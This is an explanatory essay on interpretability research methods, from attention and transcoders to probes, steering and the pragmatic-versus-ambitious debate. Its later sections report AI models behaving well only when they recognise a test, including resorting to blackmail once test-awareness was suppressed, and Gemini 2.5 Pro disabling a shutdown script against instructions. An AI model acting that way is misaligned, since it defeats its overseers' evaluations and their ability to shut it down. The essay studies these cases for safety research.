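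To check this, the team suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores for the heads that mattered, so "Sally" kept its other effects. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The team had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

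This study used SAEs on the residual stream. The team had also tried SAEs on attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention, but errors accumulated across layers and overwhelmed the explanation. The residual stream turned out to be the most practical place to put an SAE, even for studying the question it supposedly hides.

The method still explains scores better than it explains attention. A softmax turns scores into weights, so a token with a score of 3 gets most of the attention if the others score 0 and very little if one of them scores 8. A full explanation of attention therefore includes why the head did not attend to other tokens. Kamath and colleagues could find such inhibition by inspection but could not identify it automatically.

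*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still opens by saying that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". Its method uses no SAEs, probes or training, and finds small subspaces in which queries and keys match, including some for categories of meaning. Software has since begun to catch up, and Neuronpedia now supports graphs that include attention. But two years of missing software only partly explain this gap, because even the laboratory with the most resources took until July 2025 to publish a method that worked on a large model.

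### From a layer's input to its output

SAEs before and after an MLP show which latents are active at each point, but they don't give a rule that connects the two sets. The MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one latent depends on what else is active. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 leaves its output at zero, while raising $x$ from 2 to 2.5 increases its output by 0.5. A researcher who measures a latent's effect on one prompt therefore has to measure it again on the next.

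A transcoder gets round this. It has the same shape as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Each latent now has an encoder direction $e$, which it reads, and a decoder direction $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of an earlier latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ at the same position, for each unit of the earlier one's activation, is

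$$w_{s\to t} = e_t \cdot d_s .$$

With $d_s = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $e_t = (0, 1, 0.5)$, the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is 0.8. Apart from some rescaling, that number is the same for every prompt.

In an ordinary model, nobody can check whether an SAE or transcoder finds the units that the model really uses, because nobody knows what those units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. They used these neurons, which are fairly easy to interpret, as the correct answer. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder of the same size and sparsity on one layer, and compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction that each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

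The comparison slightly favours the transcoder, because the MLP in this model has almost exactly the form of a transcoder. A perfect copy was therefore possible, and 0.709 is some way short of that. Ordinary MLPs don't have this form, so the transcoder's advantage might be smaller on them. Still, the SAE, which was trained only on the MLP's output, was much worse at recovering the parts that produced it, as we would expect if a list of states is a poor guide to a computation.

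### How layers combine

One transcoder per layer leaves another difficulty. If several layers in a row each strengthen the same concept, each layer's transcoder may need its own latent for it, and a simple step turns into a long chain. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'} + b_\ell .$$

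One latent can then replace the whole chain. But a cross-layer transcoder for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. For a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B, that is 351, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. This is probably why Google DeepMind made cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders and drew attribution graphs of how the model produced its answers. Others had studied this earlier. In May 2024, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* joined attention and transcoders into graphs and examined which latents cause attention. Two months later, Google DeepMind openly released transcoders for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B.

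For most of a year, then, anyone could download the components for this kind of work, but few people put them together. Circuit studies spread after Anthropic published its method and software in 2025. The delay suggests that free components aren't enough to draw researchers in. It doesn't show how much of the later growth came from the software and how much from Anthropic's example, because the two arrived within a few months of each other.

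### Yellow bananas

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so the original graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed a strong arrow from "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but not what caused it. Finding the cause is hard partly because influence can take many routes. If each layer has eight heads, and a signal can go through any one of them or skip the layer, there are $9^{10}$ routes through ten layers, about 3.5 billion.

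Kamath and colleagues avoided the explosion by placing an SAE after every layer, so each arrow crosses only one layer. They could then record how much each head contributed to each arrow. But arrows through an MLP are again specific to the prompt, a problem transcoders had fixed.

Their most interesting graphs show how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether bananas are yellow and "No" when asked whether they are red. The team found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. They traced "Yes" back to a latent for plausible properties and "No" back to one for discordant statements. Both latents received their input from much the same latents at the word "banana", so a graph without attention could not have explained the difference.

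The difference was in the attention heads. Some attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and their output marks the statement as plausible. Other heads do so when the two clash. When the team suppressed a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one on the colour's side of the attention calculation, the first set of heads attended less, the second set attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check that 18 + 5 = 23.

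It is a good causal check because the intervention changed only the step that should matter if the explanation is correct. The result also surprised the team, which had started with the wrong hypothesis. But the study covers only a few prompts in a model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and the researchers call their conclusion about these heads preliminary.

### What the weights encode

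A transcoder is still a substitute. It has its own weights, and a researcher who wants to change the model must translate what the transcoder shows into changes to the real ones. Parameter decomposition starts from the real weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Applied to an activation $h$, one piece gives $u_c\,(v_c \cdot h)$, so it reads one direction and writes another. A piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns needs 3,840 numbers, against 2.4 million for the matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

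Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. The method looks for one in which, for each input, all but a few pieces can be removed without changing the model's output. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input.

The method requires any combination of unneeded pieces to be removable, in whole or in part, without changing the output. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary, but removing either one alone shifts the output by 3. Nobody can test every combination, so in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained against randomly chosen combinations and against others that an optimiser picked to do as much damage as possible.

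Two members of this team, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, co-wrote the December 2022 report that proposed SAEs for this task. They moved on to a different method while much of the field was adopting SAEs.

Progress has been slow. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needed less compute than an earlier version, which made the method practical to extend. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith, two independent researchers, recovered the expected circuit from a toy transformer and found pieces for "golf" and "basketball" in a single layer of GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model except its embeddings. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small.

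The decomposition produced about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, of which an average of 205 are needed per token. Some pieces of the attention matrices span several heads, and one pair together detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team also used the decomposition to edit the model's weights by hand, which changed its predictions about emotions.

With only the pieces that the second network marks as needed, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Searching for a damaging combination also makes the decomposition's output diverge from the original, by 0.83 after 20 steps and by more than 25 after 160.

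Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders. At equal sparsity, replacing all four MLPs with the pieces did less damage than replacing them with transcoders. But the team had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When both were trained for the same goal, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although they did better on goals they had not been trained on.

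Convenient tools deserve little of the blame for this. A model's weights were always as easy to download as its activations were to record. Researchers lacked a method that worked beyond toy models, and the largest model their current method has reached is almost forty times smaller than Gemma 2 2B. Prestige and habit may still have kept people away. Barez and colleagues devote sections to transcoders and cross-layer transcoders but not to parameter decomposition. In a newer paper, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues object to the heavy computation that learned dictionaries require and use the pretrained weights instead.

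### Concepts that are not single directions

SAEs, linear probes and simple steering all assume that a concept is a direction. The days of the week show how that can go wrong. A model could store day $t$, counting Monday as 0, as a point on a circle:

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big).$$

The model moves forward one day by rotating the day's point about 51 degrees around a circle. Adding one fixed vector can't do this for all seven days, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Steering by adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's also fails, because the result points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as far from the centre as either.

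An SAE could still learn one latent for each day of the week, and each latent would have a clear dashboard and a correct label. A researcher would see the circle only by comparing the latents' directions and noticing that Monday's is close to Tuesday's and Sunday's, and almost opposite Thursday's and Friday's.

Models do use circles. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 how a small transformer had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It turned the numbers into waves, which amounts to placing them on circles, and combined them with the school formula

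$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b .$$

Sharkey and colleagues mention this as a case in which researchers understood the strategy only afterwards. They also cite several works, including one by Josh Engels and colleagues in 2024, as refuting the assumption that every concept has one dimension. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar directions.

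The usual way of reading SAEs hid curved representations, because people inspected and scored latents one at a time. The decoder still contained the information, and a few lines of code would extract the angles. Convenient tools explain this neglect better than they explain the others, although the linear representation hypothesis had encouraged the same habit before dashboards existed.

### Starting from a hypothesis

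Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows a concept to occupy several dimensions. It also works in the opposite order from an SAE. The researcher first proposes a variable the model might compute, then looks for a part of the activation that behaves like it.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model answering "Two days after Monday is" stores the starting day at some layer. The researcher also runs the model on "Two days after Friday is". Call the activations $h_{\text{base}}$ for Monday and $h_{\text{source}}$ for Friday. DAS replaces the first with

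$$h_{\text{base}} + R^{T}\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula swaps the part of the activation that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. If $R$ picks out the first two of three coordinates, and they hold the day's position on the circle, then $(1, 0, 5)$ becomes $(-0.90, -0.43, 5)$. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "Sunday", since its starting day is Friday. Training adjusts $R$ over many such pairs until the model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts as often as possible.

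With two rows, $R$ can span the plane containing a circle, so DAS can find a variable that no single latent captures. DAS tests cause and effect from the start, whereas someone using an SAE has to add that test later. But researchers can only use DAS to look for variables they have already thought of, and they need pairs of prompts for which the right answer after the swap is clear. Such pairs are easy to write for days of the week but much harder for honesty.

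A search over directions can also succeed by chance, because a large enough activation will contain some subspace that fits almost any hypothesis on the training pairs, even in a random network. Researchers therefore compare their results with those from random networks and test $R$ on new prompts. If they replaced $R$ with any nonlinear function they liked, they could find nearly any variable in nearly any network, so success would not be evidence for the hypothesis.

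Potts complained that SAEs had crowded out alternatives, including DAS, which he helped to develop. He had a stake in the complaint, but it could still be right. Software was hardly an obstacle to using DAS, since TransformerLens made it easy to swap activations between prompts. The hard part was thinking of a hypothesis to test, which no pretrained suite can supply.

### Unasked, neglected or hard

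Researchers did ask all the questions discussed here, though nobody can list the ones that no one asked. They were working on attention, circuits and curved representations by 2024, and Sharkey and Braun were soon working on weights. The closest to an unasked question may be how models compute with concepts while those concepts are in superposition, on which Sharkey and colleagues found comparatively little work.

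The charge of neglect fits attention outputs and circuits built from transcoders better. Free components for studying both in Gemma 2 were available from July 2024, but researchers did little work on either for some time. They lacked a method for joining the components and, for attention, SAEs that addressed the relevant half of the question. Releasing components for more sites would have done little to fill either gap.

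Fully explaining attention or a model's weights looks hard with any existing tool. Laboratories with their own software struggled with attention for more than a year, and nobody seems to have decomposed the weights of a whole model as large as GPT-2 small. A student who avoided these problems in 2024 may have chosen work that the tools made easy, but may also have judged correctly that ten weeks were not enough for harder problems.

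## Large models, reasoning, agents and training: settings the tools did not reach

Attention and weights are hard to explain even in a small model that reads one short sentence. Other questions arise only when a model is very large, writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, works as an agent, or is still in training. By 2025 some of these questions had become urgent for companies that test new models before release, but the usual set-up of one SAE, one layer and a few lines of text did little to answer them.

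### What gets harder

Size is the simplest obstacle. In the usual 16-bit format a parameter takes two bytes, so Gemma 2 2B fills about 5 gigabytes of memory and runs on a gaming card. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, fills 810 gigabytes and needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. The larger model's residual stream has 16,384 dimensions. Storing 4 billion residual-stream vectors from a single layer would take about 130 terabytes, and an SAE with eight latents per dimension would have 4.3 billion weights, more than the whole of Gemma 2 2B. Methods that span several layers need even more resources. Barez and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model of only 9 billion parameters.

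Many of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models. In place of one MLP per layer they have many, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_e(x)\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(x),$$

where $g_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $e$. An SAE on the residual stream works as before. But suppose a researcher wants to explain what one expert computes, in a layer that has 256 experts and uses 8 per token. That expert sees about 3% of the tokens, so collecting 4 billion examples of its work means running the model on about 128 billion tokens. A small change to $x$ can also swap one expert for another and make the output jump, so someone who steers the model may be testing her vector and a change of experts at the same time. These problems are not fatal, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for which transcoders exist, is a mixture-of-experts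 model.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.35. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "Wait" if the number is below the probability. The intervention changes nothing if the draw is 0.20 or 0.80, but if it is 0.32, the token changes and perhaps everything after it does too. For a given draw, the token changes only when the probability crosses the number drawn. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so methods that use gradients to trace an output backwards can't get past the sampling step.

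Researchers can run the model many times instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in how often a behavior occurs, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 1,400 runs with the intervention and 1,400 without. At 10,000 tokens a run, that is 28 million tokens for one comparison. An attribution graph doesn't remove the need for these runs, because it explains only one of the 10,000 predictions in each run.

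Agents produce even longer transcripts, because they act in steps, running commands and reading the results. With 100 active latents per token, a 100,000-token transcript yields 10 million latent activations at one layer, and each attention head compares about 5 billion pairs of positions. The cause of a strange action may be a line in a file that the agent opened much earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team lists sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool use among its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off.

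Following a concept through training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Ideally, each checkpoint would have its own SAE. Training SAEs for a hundred checkpoints at one layer would take eight TPU chips more than three months, at the speed Gemma Scope's makers measured for a wide SAE on the 9B model. The SAEs would also be hard to compare, because two SAEs can learn different latents even from the same activations. A latent that first appears in the fiftieth checkpoint's SAE may represent a concept that the model had already learned but earlier SAEs missed. Probes are easier to use across checkpoints because the labelled examples stay the same.

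Companies also rarely release their checkpoints, which Barez and colleagues say still makes training hard to study. The existing work is promising. In one 2026 study they describe, activations measured before finetuning predicted how well aligned a model would be afterwards. In another, internal features sometimes revealed that a model was becoming misaligned before behavioural tests did.

### Borrowing a large model

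Shared servers have largely solved the memory problem for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded on its own machines, at times including Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher can use these models through nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations. She writes her code as if the model were on her laptop, and nnsight sends her instructions to NDIF, which runs the model with them and returns only the values she chose to keep. One residual-stream vector for each of 1,000 texts comes to about 33 megabytes, so she can train a probe on them on her laptop.

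From 2024, then, limited memory was a weaker reason to stay with a model 150 times smaller. Remote access favours methods that need few activations, such as probes, steering vectors and swaps between prompts. SAEs are less attractive because researchers would have to train their own on billions of activations from someone else's machine. NDIF doesn't solve the problems of random sampling or missing checkpoints, and it can't serve models whose owners keep the weights secret, including those studied in two of the most discussed investigations of 2025.

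### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model and measured a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in scenarios it identified as tests. More convincing tests were hard to write because Claude could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them.

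Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering instead. As Nanda describes it, they made a vector by contrasting prompts like "you're in a test" with prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while Claude worked through the tests. Claude then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this vector, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

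The experiment is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that the true figure is 8%. If the vector combined a direction for "this is a test" with one for "behave ethically", subtracting it would make a well-behaved model worse, and the result would look the same as if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. The DeepMind team raises this possibility in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* but doesn't think it happened. Lindsey's team also found that several vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours under test, so a vector's effect on what Claude wrote about tests did not determine how it would behave.

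Nanda thinks nobody could have studied this behaviour in 2024, because the models of the time didn't show it clearly enough. People had predicted it for years, but before 2025 the evidence was little more than models remarking that a passage looked like a memory test. Better software for Gemma 2 would not have helped much. Access mattered more once the behaviour appeared, since only Anthropic could steer its own model. As a partial substitute, outsiders can now finetune an open model on invented documents until it behaves differently under test, as Hua and colleagues have done, and then try to undo the effect.

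### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

The second investigation needed no access to activations. DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a command line and a series of maths problems. Gemini had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through it was told that running the command again would lead to its shutdown. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

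Looking inside a model as large as Gemini would have been expensive, so the team began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. The team then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini complied with the shutdown every time.

Most of the evidence comes from the edit to the prompt. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible but unfaithful, so the chain of thought only suggested an explanation, which the edit then tested. The result doesn't exclude every worrying explanation, because a model hiding its aims might also obey an unambiguous order. It also may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group that studies such behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally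 resisted with the clearer prompt, and the DeepMind team couldn't investigate those models because they are closed.

An SAE might have added something to this study, but progress was possible without one. Anyone who could prompt Gemini and read its reasoning could have done the study, so a lack of interpretability software is a poor explanation for why it didn't happen sooner.

Open models with 70 billion parameters were available in 2023, so researchers who avoided them probably did so because of memory and cost. The Pythia models, also from 2023, came with 154 public checkpoints each, so researchers could have given training more attention much earlier, at least in small models. The extra work of comparing checkpoints may well have put them off. Strong open reasoning models, by contrast, appeared only around the start of 2025.

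Outsiders did take up reasoning after that. In a project that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts in simplified form, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. For each token they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token $v$. If one gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5, the other gives it 0.05, and they divide the rest in the same proportions, $D$ is about 0.83. It is zero where they agree.

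The large differences between the base and reasoning models were mostly at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those where the model goes back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at continuing. Perhaps it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to apply a steering vector that induced backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This was a useful question about long chains of thought that they could study without computing gradients through them.

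### Starting from the problem

The DeepMind team used cases like these to argue for a different way of choosing research projects. A project should begin with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Since future models aren't available, the researcher picks a proxy task on a current model, such as making Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave as though it were not in a test. The proxy is good enough if success would convince her that she had made progress towards the goal. She then tries the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering, and develops a new method only if they fail.

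Proxy tasks can also involve training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but the method that worked removed, during finetuning, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

The team lets researchers explore out of curiosity, but aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It advises them to drop an exploration if they can't find an objective test of what they think they have learned.

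This advice invites the streetlight charge again, because tasks with a clear score, methods that need little computing power and a two-week limit are all convenient. The team recommends simple methods to outsiders partly because they need less computing power and less software. When no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait, which invites the same charge. For example, it calls detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but hard to study productively until such models take a clearer form.

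One commenter on the post accepted the comparison and defended the man. He should look under the lamp first, because if the keys are there he will find them sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are under the lamp, where a search takes an hour, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark, where it takes ten. The expected time is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 11 = 9.0 \ \text{hours if he starts under the lamp,}\qquad 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 11 = 10.2 \ \text{if he starts in the dark.}$$

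Researchers do better to start where looking is easiest, even if the answer is probably elsewhere, as long as they move on after a short time. The team's two-week limit therefore strengthens its case. The team also chooses its goal before its method, which it did not do in its 2024 SAE work.

The calculation assumes that researchers can recognise what they are looking for, but a proxy task can reward something that only looks like the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches models writing "I should lie now" but misses those that deceive more carefully. A commenter raised a related doubt about whether easy methods would keep working. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secret by writing the opening words of a confession and letting the model continue. This may work only because current models don't resist it, and a more capable model may notice the trick.

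*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that research on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, and will survive only when it outperforms those methods. It predicts that work that teaches people something without improving a score will disappear. Its example is the NLA, a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers warn that the describing model may report things that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA could therefore be a useful monitor without explaining anything.

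This worry is partly right, but the DeepMind team accepts understanding itself as a task. Its examples include finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model and making any risky prediction about what an intervention will do. The worry applies more to how reviewers and employers might use the advice than to the advice itself.

Another commenter went further and argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concedes that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some fraction of the field should pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. The team may be right, but the field has a poor record of judging what matters. Potts recalls in *Assessing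 skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular subject in AI almost overnight in 2022, and he worries about steering people away from topics that later prove significant.

### How small is too small?

The team is also doubtful about GPT-2 small. It excludes tiny language models, toy models and models specially trained to misbehave from its list of generally useful settings, because findings about them may be quirks that don't carry over to the most capable systems. It would support such a project only if the goal and test were unusually convincing.

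Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended research on small models a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He wants to fully understand how networks work, partly because a safety method is more likely to keep working on new models if people know why it works on current ones. He thinks researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2, so a method they can't use on the largest models may still be a necessary step.

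Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total (64 per head), to explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in the sentence about the store. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did this in new models that it trained to have simple circuits. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models, but that is a guess. He also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from his own models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

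Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their written explanations and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind that he can think of. That leaves plenty of room for progress, but researchers can't compare methods that all score zero, so for now he has to use weaker tests. A critic replied that a person could never hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and asked how the ambitious aim differs from the pragmatic one if it is only to give more reliable answers to particular questions.

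ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) gives a more exact idea of what full understanding would involve. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, released networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. For a list of two, ARC found weights that do this perfectly. After reading $x_0$ and then $x_1$, the network's two neurons hold

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

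The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position. A trained version with the same ten parameters does nearly the same thing and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC calculated that error rate from the weights. Estimating it by testing would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs.

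ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has explained 5 of the network's 16 neurons, which track the largest number so far, in some cases with one number left out. ARC can't yet calculate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as it can estimate it by testing random inputs. That standard is demanding because 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even accepted explanations of small networks can turn out to be unfinished. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers explained networks trained on a type of algebra, in 2024 others offered a rival explanation, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete.

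ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormously complex ones. This is almost the opposite of DeepMind's complaint. The models that free SAEs made popular fall between these extremes. Gemma 2 2B has about six million times as many parameters as the network ARC could not fully explain, yet it is far too weak to do the work of a modern agent. It was a reasonable place to develop a method, provided somebody then tried the method elsewhere.
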